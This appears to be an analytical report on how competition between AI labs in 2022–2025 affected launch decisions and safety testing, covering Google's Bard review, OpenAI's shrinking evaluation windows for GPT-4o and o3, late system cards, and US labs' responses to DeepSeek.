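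In April 2023, Bloomberg published the most detailed account of Bard's review, which also ran in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The article draws on 18 current and former employees and on internal documents.

In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group that upheld the company's AI principles that faster releases might require compromises. Google scored products on several measures before release. Engineers would still have to reach 100% on child safety, but for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough instead of 99%.

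Google then asked employees to try Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another asked how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would have ended in a crash. A third wrote that Bard's answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

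In March, members of Gennai's team warned in a risk evaluation that Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready. Gennai overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. The New York Times had published a similar account in early April, shortly before Bloomberg's. The Times article also ran in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Two people told the Times that two reviewers had recommended blocking the release, and that Gennai had deleted the recommendation and played down the risks.

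Gennai disputes much of this. She told the Times that she "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, because she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They judged that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

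Bloomberg's 18 sources may have been unhappy with the outcome, and some may also have talked to the Times, so the two reports may not be fully independent. But in her replies, Gennai didn't dispute the central fact that the reviewers had recommended against release. She said that because Bard was an experiment, they weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed.

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had settled on the word "experiment" in December 2022 because the public might forgive an experiment's faults. By March 2023, the label was also a reason to leave the reviewers' advice out of the evaluation. Google was still calling Bard an experiment in October 2023.

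The rush after the code red weakened a review process that hadn't been strong before. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary outside research papers, cloud deals and a few sensitive subjects. But some staff thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's hurry began before ChatGPT's release. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, saw a preview of OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to use it. In October, a month before ChatGPT came out, the company moved most of its Ethics and Society team, one of its largest groups working on responsible design, into other departments. It laid off the rest in mid-March 2023.

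Nadella was open about targeting Google. Fortune (2023) reported that he called it "the 800-pound gorilla" of search and said he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Microsoft put the new Bing behind a waiting list. Users soon had disturbing conversations with it, so Microsoft limited the length of chats.

In March a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, told colleagues in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things they could fix later. He argued that the first company to market wins in the long run, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, said that six years of work on ethics had allowed the company to move "nimbly and thoughtfully".

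Schillace's theory did not hold up well in search. By October, Nadella was telling an antitrust court that he couldn't even brush his teeth without feeling Google's search power (Oreskovic, 2023, *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*). He later attributed his challenge to Google to "exuberance" (The Decoder, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search*). ChatGPT is better evidence for the theory, with an estimated 100 million monthly users by April. But executives had to decide before they knew whether Bing or ChatGPT would prove typical, and a manager who believes that weeks are decisive will cut tests even if he is wrong.

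### Anthropic

Anthropic had also held back a chatbot. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

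That October, Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and her co-authors Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels described the decision in *Decoding Intentions* as a costly signal, meaning an action that is believable because someone who didn't mean it would lose too much by taking it. They argued that by waiting until another company had a similar product on the market, Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Toner's reading deserves some weight because she was praising a competitor in a comparison that reflected badly on OpenAI.

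Anthropic gave up the chance to be first by holding Claude back, but its restraint lasted only until someone else released a comparable chatbot. Even before then, it may not have calmed its rivals. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that, after hearing rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, OpenAI's leaders ordered that ChatGPT be launched within weeks. If so, rumours of the unreleased Claude helped start the race that Anthropic was trying not to start.

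### Baidu

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, was responding to a foreign rival. It announced Ernie Bot on 7 February, the day after Google announced Bard. *Search War!*, an article on that week's launches, counted Baidu in the same contest as Google and Microsoft. Baidu presented the chatbot on 16 March using recorded demonstrations, and its shares fell by as much as 10% that day. Its chief executive, Robin Li, admitted Ernie Bot was imperfect and said he was launching it because of market demand.

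| Company | Chatbot | First opened to outside users | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Bard (trusted testers) | 6 February 2023 | 68 |
| Microsoft | Bing chat (waiting list) | 7 February 2023 | 69 |
| Anthropic | Claude | 14 March 2023 | 104 |
| Baidu | Ernie Bot (invited users) | 16 March 2023 | 106 |
| Google | Bard (public, limited) | 21 March 2023 | 111 |

Baidu moved about as fast as Google, so a foreign release can hurry a lab. But OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China, so Baidu stood to lose few users to it directly. Chinese companies learned from ChatGPT what customers would want, and Baidu then had to worry that another Chinese company would supply it first, as several tried to do in the following months. Baidu didn't open Ernie Bot to the general public until 31 August, after the government had approved it.

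### Which rival mattered to Google

OpenAI moved first, and within Google, leaders named it as the threat. Pichai's public announcement, *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023), presented Bard as the next stage of a plan already six years old. None of the leaked memos, recordings or slides, as the newspapers described them, gives China as a reason to hurry. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led an ethics team at Twitter, told the Washington Post that people in her field had expected China to push the United States, but it "looks like it's start-ups".

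Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's release. It could respond that quickly because it already had LaMDA, so it needed no research breakthrough and only had to decide to release a model it had previously judged unfit. At first, therefore, Google was racing to review and release a model, although the code red also redirected research staff.

No Chinese chatbot of comparable quality existed in November 2022, so Google had no Chinese launch to react to. The case therefore shows that a domestic rival is enough to hurry a lab, but not that a foreign one would have had no effect. Google was afraid of losing search users, and a Chinese chatbot with as many American users as ChatGPT would plausibly have worried it just as much.

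### Harm from haste

Most of Bard's faults weren't caused by the hurry to release it, since every chatbot of the time made things up. Microsoft's demonstration of Bing also contained errors, and ChatGPT had been giving false answers to millions of people since December. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, compared such models to a child who invents an answer because he thinks he has to give one. Another two months of testing would have found more of Bard's dangerous answers about planes and scuba diving, but nobody knew how to train a model to stop inventing answers. None of the newspapers reported that anyone had been hurt by following Bard's advice, and bad advice was already available from ChatGPT.

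The telescope error is a more plausible example of harm caused by haste, since someone could have checked the answer before Google published it, but the people harmed were Google's shareholders.

The clearest losses were in how Google decided to release Bard. It moved Trust and Safety staff into product work, discussed a lower score for fairness and removed a recommendation against release from a risk evaluation. These would have been losses even if Bard had proved harmless, because Google would use the same process to judge the next, more capable model. Trusted testers had Bard for 43 days before the public did, and employees had time to find and record its worst answers. In this case, pressure from OpenAI shortened the testing less than it reduced the weight Google's managers gave to the results.

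## How OpenAI's safety-testing time shrank, 2023–2025, and who was blamed

Google gave its testers time to examine Bard, then overruled them. Over the next two years, OpenAI's testers complained that they had too little time. Some had six months to examine GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. In May 2024, staff fitted the main risk tests for GPT-4o into a week, and in April 2025 some testers had less than a week with o3.

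Most accounts attribute the rushed testing to competition, but they disagree about which competitors were responsible. For GPT-4o, reporters who had talked to insiders blamed competition from Google. For o3, the insiders didn't name a competitor, but journalists did, with some naming American companies and others the Chinese lab DeepSeek.

### GPT-4 and the six-month window

The six-month figure comes from people who spoke to Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times in April 2025. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) transcribes her article. One person who had tested GPT-4 told her that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Testers with only one week would have missed those capabilities, unless testing had become much faster since then.

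The figure is probably about right, although these people were recalling events from more than two years earlier and some were angry with OpenAI. OpenAI accepted in its reply to the newspaper that its tests now took less time, and EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a secondary source, attributes a figure of more than six months to OpenAI's system card.

During those six months, OpenAI also hurried to release ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, while testers were still examining GPT-4. It reportedly did so after hearing rumours about Anthropic's chatbot. Competition from a domestic rival had sped up a launch without shortening GPT-4's tests. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back because no public model came close to it. Once Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in February 2024, OpenAI had more to lose by waiting.

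### GPT-4o and Google's conference

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. Its Preparedness Framework is its written policy for testing models for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework was GPT-4o, which could talk and interpret images as well as write. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, the month it released o3.

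In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through new tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," one person said.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed the one-week figure. He said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but he admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Because he was defending the company and had no reason to understate the testing time, the one-week figure is better supported than the figures for GPT-4 or o3.

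His account also shows that GPT-4o received testing beyond that week. In April he had warned leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be tight. The team then rehearsed the tests and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that work could start as soon as the model arrived. They also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

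The fallback was a sensible precaution and may well have protected users. But it also meant that after a bad result, OpenAI would have launched a different version and could have kept the same date. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews test results, was told in advance that it would have little time to study them.

None of the people quoted in the Post's article named a competitor, but Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) wrote in Fortune, in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, that Google had "largely dictated" the deadline. Their sources said OpenAI knew that Google planned to announce AI features, and tease a model with similar abilities to GPT-4o, at its I/O developer conference on 14 May. OpenAI scheduled its own event for 13 May to draw attention away from Google.

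According to one source, the teams had nine days for safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. They pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for safety teams over the objections of commercial staff, but this time she told them the date couldn't move. A Wall Street Journal report, which Beebom summarised, also gave nine days and said Altman wanted to launch before I/O to upstage Google. The nine days and the Post's single week may both be right, if the week covered only the Preparedness tests and the nine days covered all the safety work.

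OpenAI denied the account and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determined when it released models. That is hard to reconcile with what a member of its preparedness team said, because he knew in April that testing would be tight for a May launch. OpenAI had therefore set the date before it had the test results.

The launch fell on the eve of Google's I/O conference, as Fortune (2024) pointed out that day. A weekday in May picked at random would have had a one in 23 chance of being that day. This doesn't prove that OpenAI chose the date because of Google, but it is much better evidence than two launches in the same month, because I/O had a fixed public date that OpenAI could plan around. Together with the insiders' accounts, it makes Google the most likely reason for the deadline.

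Lawsuits have since repeated the claim. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that Altman moved up GPT-4o's deadline to compete with Google and so "made proper safety testing impossible". In a press release about other suits, the Tech Justice Law Project accuses OpenAI of compressing months of tests into a week to beat Google's Gemini to market. The plaintiffs are seeking damages, and the press release relies partly on the preparedness team's admission to the Post, so these allegations add little independent evidence about Google. The suits could still provide useful evidence if they force OpenAI to hand over its messages from April and May 2024.

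The short testing window may have led OpenAI to miss a problem. OpenAI's policy was not to release any model it rated a "high" or "critical" risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* rates the model low risk in three categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion, which measures how well a model changes people's minds. After the launch, according to Kahn and colleagues' source, a safety researcher found that the persuasion risk might be high. OpenAI said those later tests were flawed.

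If the researcher was right, OpenAI had released a model that its own rules barred. Even if OpenAI was right and no rule was broken, after the model's release its staff still had to work out why two sets of tests disagreed. According to Beebom's summary, testers had no time to double-check their results before the launch, when such a disagreement would have been easiest to deal with.

### Leike's resignation

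Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI within days of GPT-4o's launch. He and Ilya Sutskever, who left the same week, had led the superalignment team, which worked on how to control future AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

*OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026) reports that he also described his team as "sailing against the wind" and said it struggled to get computing power. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) gives some support to his complaint about resources. Its sources said that OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power for work on the most dangerous kind of AI and never delivered it.

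In the longer version of his statement that Fortune (2024) quoted, Leike was talking about "the past years", though people often quote him as if he were describing the GPT-4o launch. His own team did long-term research rather than pre-release tests. The statement is good evidence that a senior insider thought safety was losing out to products, but it isn't evidence about which competitor was responsible, since he blamed OpenAI's priorities. He then joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he probably didn't need to criticise OpenAI in public to get the job.

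William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned that February, said in a podcast interview that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left three months before GPT-4o came out, so OpenAI's hurry can't have begun with that year's Google conference.

### o1 and the investors

OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. Kahn and colleagues don't say how long it was tested, but they report a similar argument inside the company. Many teams under Murati thought o1 wasn't ready, and some staff thought it wasn't safe enough. Altman pushed for a release almost as soon as training ended, and managers overruled the objections.

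The source gave a different reason this time. OpenAI was raising as much as $7 billion, and Altman was eager to show potential investors that its models were still better than its competitors'. Competition still mattered indirectly, because the investors wanted to know whether OpenAI was ahead. But no particular competitor's launch set the date, whereas Google's conference apparently had in May.

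OpenAI responded with a statement from two members of its board's safety committee, computer scientist Zico Kolter and former National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone. They said that the release showed rigorous evaluation and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. But the post-training team, which makes a trained model more helpful and safer, was still refining o1 weeks after its release, and OpenAI normally finished that work before releasing a model.

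### Who blamed DeepSeek for the rush over o3

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and invited safety researchers to apply for early access (Goldman, 2024). Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Criddle, whose article appeared the following April, that the tests had become less thorough and that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for evaluations. She wrote that some testers were getting less than a week with o3, which OpenAI hoped to release the next week. OpenAI released it on 16 April.

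An outside evaluator partly confirmed the account. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, said it had relatively little time to test o3 and had spent longer on o1, according to TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time*. METR made the statement under its own name, unlike the eight people in the Financial Times. But we can't tell from the comparison with o1 how many days METR had or why the times differed.

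Criddle attributes only the words "competitive pressures" to people familiar with the matter, and adds in her own words that OpenAI was racing Meta, Google and xAI. One tester said OpenAI wanted the model out faster because more people wanted it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that AI companies were under pressure "to race each other". None of these sources, as quoted, named a competitor. Goldbach's transcription of the article doesn't mention DeepSeek or open-weight models.

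Other publications then summarised the article, and several changed the attribution:

- The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* turned Criddle's list into something the sources had said.
- City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* gave the same three companies without crediting the sources, which is closer to the original.
- Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) added "new Chinese entrants such as DeepSeek" as background, on the day the report came out.
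- TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) went further three days later, writing that the rush "is attributed to" OpenAI's wish to keep its edge as open-weight models from DeepSeek and others gained ground. It didn't say who had made that attribution.
- Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* placed DeepSeek's cheap models directly after a sentence about what the Financial Times had disclosed.

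*OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) named no competitor, which was the most accurate choice. The Financial Times article doesn't claim that Chinese competition cut OpenAI's testing time, so it shouldn't be cited as evidence for that. People summarising the report therefore added DeepSeek themselves, which is understandable because DeepSeek's R1 had been big news in January.

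This does not show what OpenAI's managers were thinking. They may have worried about DeepSeek without telling the testers. Criddle's list is also a reporter's judgement, and it should count for more than the later summaries only because she had talked to the people involved.

The timing suggests that pressure came somewhat more from Google than from DeepSeek. Gemini 2.5 Pro had led Epoch AI's index for only sixteen days when o3 overtook it, whereas DeepSeek's R1 was almost three months old. OpenAI had also announced o3 a month before R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have affected when o3 was released but not the decision to build it. Still, a short gap between launches is weak evidence on its own. Investors seem a less likely cause than they were for o1, because OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round earlier that month.

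The table separates what insiders said about each launch from what writers added:

| Model | Testing window | Source | Rival named | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months | Financial Times, in Goldbach | None | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for the Preparedness tests | Washington Post, in the Sun Journal | None | – |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Nine days for safety assessments | Kahn and colleagues | Google | The reporters, drawing on insiders |
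| o1, September 2024 | Not reported | Kahn and colleagues | None; the source pointed to investors | – |
| o3, April 2025 | Under a week for some testers | Financial Times, in Goldbach | Meta, Google and xAI | The reporter |
| o3, April 2025 | "Just days" | TechBriefly | DeepSeek | The summary's writer |

### Did OpenAI test less, or only faster?

The windows in the table measure different things. GPT-4's six months covers the whole period in which outsiders had access. GPT-4o's week covers one set of tests, after staff had examined an earlier version. The o3 figure applies only to some testers, and others may have had a version of the model since the winter. EA Crux Project calculates that evaluation time fell by more than 95% between GPT-4 and o3. The arithmetic is right, but it compares the longest period anyone had with GPT-4 to the shortest period anyone had with o3.

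The number of days is also a poor measure of the amount of work. Nine days at 20 hours a day come to 180 hours, more than four ordinary working weeks. The people who tested GPT-4o may have worked nearly as many hours as they would have in a relaxed month, though probably with more mistakes. OpenAI also had fewer testers later on, as nearly half of its safety researchers resigned in the six months before October 2024.

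OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. The efficiency argument is convincing for some tests. For example, OpenAI used 4,000 short-answer factual questions to measure how often o3 made things up. A computer can ask and mark those in hours, so having a week instead of six months does not weaken that test.

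Automation helps much less when testers don't yet know what to look for. A person trying to get a model to help with a novel attack has to think of the attack, try it, and change approach when the model refuses. GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of its dangerous capabilities, which an automated test could now catch quickly only because people have already found them.

OpenAI also cut back on testing customised versions of its models. It had committed to building these versions by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialised material, such as virology data. This may reveal abilities that the ordinary version doesn't show but a determined person could bring out. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder found that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, mentioned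 a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving a biological task but gave no such result for newer models.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that without these tests, labs could be underestimating the worst risks of their models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for the tests and that its methods were the best it could use. The lack of a standard method doesn't explain why OpenAI would test an old model but not the new ones. Cost may be part of the answer. People familiar with the tests said the work required outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power, so OpenAI might have economised on it even without pressure from a close rival.

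The newspaper's sources were also concerned that OpenAI often tested "checkpoints", versions saved before the model was finished, and then kept improving the model. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. If so, testing them early is a good way to gain time, and the few days spent on the final version matter less. OpenAI could prove this with little effort by running the same automated tests on the released model and publishing both sets of results.

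A related argument is that a model only slightly better than the last one needs less fresh testing. This fits GPT-4o fairly well. OpenAI says it concentrated its additional safety work on the model's new voice abilities, and that its outside testers looked at risks specific to spoken input and output. The argument is riskier when a lab applies it to several models in a row. Each model may be a small step from the one before, but if testers run the expensive tests only on the first, the results gradually stop describing the models people use.

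To let outsiders tell faster testing from less testing, OpenAI would have to publish when each group of testers got access, to which version, and which planned tests they dropped. The date on which testers found each serious problem would be the most useful information. A week was probably long enough if they found nearly everything in the first two days and nothing in the last three, but too short if they were still finding problems at a steady rate when time ran out. The discovery two months into GPT-4's testing is only one such observation, but it favours longer windows.

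Murati's earlier delays show that test results could move a launch at OpenAI. In August 2026, the company paused parts of its work on a model called Astra over its cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. With GPT-4o, by contrast, the launch date was fixed and the tests had to fit into the time before it.

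### Late and missing system cards

A system card should supply some of these facts, but labs don't always publish one in time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety report, and the report was still missing on 9 April 2025. Fortune's *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025) called this an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a model card, its name for a system card, later that April.

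OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month without a technical safety report, according to EA Crux Project. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card and published one only in August. OpenAI had also been late in 2024, when it published GPT-4o's system card in August, nearly three months after releasing the model.

When a lab publishes a safety report late, outsiders lose the chance to object before the model is in wide use. The delay doesn't prove that the lab skipped the tests, or show which competitor hurried it, if any did. Google may have finished its evaluations before the launch and been slow to write them up, which would be a failure of openness more than of safety. For at least part of the sixteen days in which Google held first place on Epoch AI's index, the leading model had no published safety report. Some of the people testing the American model that replaced it had less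 than a week to do so.

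## DeepSeek and later Chinese models: how US labs responded

In January 2025, Sam Altman publicly promised to bring OpenAI's releases forward because of a Chinese competitor. If foreign rivals determine how fast American labs move, we should see evidence of it in the months that followed.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. Like OpenAI's o1, the model reasoned at length before answering, and DeepSeek claimed it performed about as well. R1 was also much cheaper. People could use it free in DeepSeek's app, and developers could download the model. By the following weekend the app had passed ChatGPT to top Apple's list of free apps, according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. The Wall Street Journal had also reported that DeepSeek spent just $5.6 million on training its latest models, which made people ask why American companies were spending billions. On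 Monday 27 January investors sold technology shares, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

That night Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price, welcomed the competition and added, "we will pull up some releases." He was promising earlier launches rather than different research, since he also wrote that OpenAI was mostly excited to carry on with its research plans, in a part of the post reprinted in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025).

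Reporters and Altman himself have linked five of OpenAI's later moves to DeepSeek. OpenAI had already scheduled one of them before R1 came out:

| OpenAI's move | Date in 2025 | Position before R1 | Probable effect of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of o3-mini | 31 January | Planned for about the end of January | None on the date |
| A reasoning model for free users | Promised 23 January | No public promise | Some |
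| Deep research | 2 February | No public date | A launch days or weeks earlier, at most |
| Fuller display of a model's reasoning | By 7 February | OpenAI hid it on purpose | Strong |
| An open-weight model | Planned 31 March, released 5 August | No public plan | Strong, but not the only cause |

### Release dates

o3-mini, a small reasoning model, came out four days after Altman's post. Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) set the launch against R1, and OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, encouraged that reading when he told CNBC that the company's mission was to make sure the United States "wins this race".

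OpenAI had planned the release of o3-mini before R1 came out. Quartz reported that on 20 December Altman said OpenAI planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after. On 17 January, three days before R1, he wrote in a post quoted by Windows Central (2025) that OpenAI had finalised a version of o3-mini and would ship it in about two weeks. OpenAI released it on 31 January.

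Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025) also covered the 17 January post, but named Google's parent company, Alphabet, as the rival. Within two weeks, the same model was part of a story about China, though its schedule had not changed.

OpenAI didn't release the full o3 early either. Its December plan was to launch o3 "shortly after" o3-mini, but it released o3 75 days later. However rushed its testing was, DeepSeek hadn't made OpenAI bring the launch forward.

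Deep research, a tool that searches the web for tens of minutes and then writes a report, is a better candidate for a release that Altman "pulled up". OpenAI launched it 13 days after R1, and Techzine treated it as one of the early releases he had promised. He may well have moved it up, but not by much. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* says the tool ran on a version of o3 adapted for browsing and data analysis. OpenAI had shown o3 in December, and it is unlikely to have adapted the model and built the tool in 13 days.

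OpenAI may have had other reasons for choosing the date. It unveiled the tool just before high-level meetings in Tokyo, according to AFP's *OpenAI announces new 'deep research' tool for ChatGPT* (2025). *Agents Go Deep*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Google had launched a similar product with the same name in December. Without an earlier internal date for comparison, we can't tell how much any of these reasons mattered.

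### Free access and prices

On 23 January Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini, in a post quoted by TechRadar's *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all* (2025). Free users had never had a reasoning model before. The post came three days after R1's release but before DeepSeek's app topped the App Store and the market fell, so OpenAI may already have made the decision.

Altman later gave DeepSeek some of the credit for a change in policy. In March he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that the episode had made him rethink what free users should get, and that they would also get GPT-5. This is only a public statement made two months afterwards, but he had no obvious reason to invent an admission that a competitor had caught OpenAI off guard.

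The price of o3-mini for developers is weaker evidence that OpenAI was responding to DeepSeek. According to the OpenAI (2025) launch post, o3-mini kept the low cost of o1-mini, the small model it replaced. The Decoder reported that o3-mini cost developers 93% less than o1, but o1 was a larger model. Techzine reported that o3-mini was still more expensive than DeepSeek's R1.

Costs were also falling before DeepSeek became famous. Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk soon after R1's release that the cost of making a model of a given quality had been dropping roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost would have fallen by about 93% between GPT-4's launch in March 2023 and o3-mini's. OpenAI says its price per token (a word or part of a word) fell by 95% over the same period. Costs and prices are different, but the two figures are close enough that there is little sign OpenAI made an extra cut in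 response to DeepSeek.

### Visible reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI had shown users only a brief overview of these steps to keep rivals from using the full text, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Rivals could have used the full text for distillation. DeepSeek let everyone read R1's reasoning, and many people found it fascinating.

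By 7 February OpenAI had changed o3-mini to show a more detailed version of its reasoning (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*). Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI had good reasons for hiding the reasoning, but that doing so left "space for somebody else to have a viral moment". He called it a good wake-up call.

OpenAI's policy reversal is the clearest response to DeepSeek in the episode. The company reversed a deliberate policy within 18 days, and its chief executive gave the Chinese competitor as the reason. Engineers could also make the change quickly. It gave OpenAI's rivals a little more to copy but did not reduce the time its testers had.

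### The open-weight model

OpenAI took longer to decide to release an open-weight model. On 31 January, Altman wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority, as AFP's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported. On 31 March, 70 days after R1, he announced that OpenAI would release one within several months, its first since GPT-2 in 2019.

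DeepSeek was an obvious reason for OpenAI's plan to release an open model, but *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reports several others from people in the industry. One was that OpenAI had nothing to sell to a bank that didn't want customer data to leave its own computers. Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, didn't see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek. He thought OpenAI wanted influence among developers and would have to take on Meta to get it. Rao was an outsider making an informed guess, but Altman's posts support him on Meta. Altman promised not to do anything "silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users from using OpenAI's model, a restriction in the licence for Meta's Llama models.

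Chris Lehane, who deals with governments as OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the balance between open and closed models would help "U.S.-led democratic AI" prevail over China's. Altman's post about the same decision referred to an American rival instead.

In August Altman told CNBC that without OpenAI's model, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. He said this "loomed large" in the decision to release the model, though it wasn't the only factor. NDTV's report on his remarks lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 among the influences. But Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July, more than three months after OpenAI announced its plan to release the model, so it can't have prompted the decision.

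### Two delays

OpenAI then postponed the model twice while Chinese labs kept releasing theirs. In June it said an unexpected technical advance needed more time, according to ActuIA. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, Altman announced another delay. He said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas", and he gave no new date.

BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes a post explaining that OpenAI couldn't recall an open-weight model. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, who made the same point and called the model "phenomenal".

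Moonshot launched Kimi K2 on the same day, according to the Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, read the delay as a sign that OpenAI was finding it hard to keep up with the Chinese open-source movement. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, 25 days after the second delay and more than six months after R1.

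OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model counts heavily against the view that foreign rivals set the pace for US labs. The model was the OpenAI product that competed most directly with Chinese labs, yet OpenAI postponed it by weeks on the day a strong Chinese alternative, Kimi K2, appeared. OpenAI could also have wanted time to improve the model because Kimi K2 had made it look weak, and it would be hard to tell from outside whether that was the reason.

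The safety explanation is more convincing, though, because OpenAI had test results to support it. Along with the models, it published a study in which its staff fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Insiders had complained in April that OpenAI was neglecting this kind of test.

R1 also came too late to shorten the tests on o3-mini. On 17 January, Altman announced that the version was final and thanked the outside safety researchers who had tested it. OpenAI says it assessed the model's risks in the same way as o1's. Deep research looks more hurried, since OpenAI published its system card on 25 February, three weeks after subscribers to its most expensive plan got the tool. But the late system card is only weak evidence of rushed tests, and Google's version of the tool also gave OpenAI a reason to hurry.

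DeepSeek may have weakened the case for caution in a less direct way. Altman told Stratechery in March that AI was going to spread everywhere, and asked who would care whether OpenAI's model or someone else's did something bad, though he added that he would still like OpenAI to be as responsible as it could. Four months later he postponed OpenAI's open-weight release for more tests, which fits the second remark better than the first.

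### Meta and Llama 4

Meta had more reason than OpenAI to feel threatened by R1 because, like DeepSeek, it gave its models away. Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* presents DeepSeek's rise as a wake-up call for Mark Zuckerberg. It quotes him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that China was "running at it super hard" and that any open model everyone used should be American. But Rogan published that interview on 10 January, ten days before R1's release, so Zuckerberg was already worried about China. After the market fell, he kept to Meta's planned $60 billion investment in AI.

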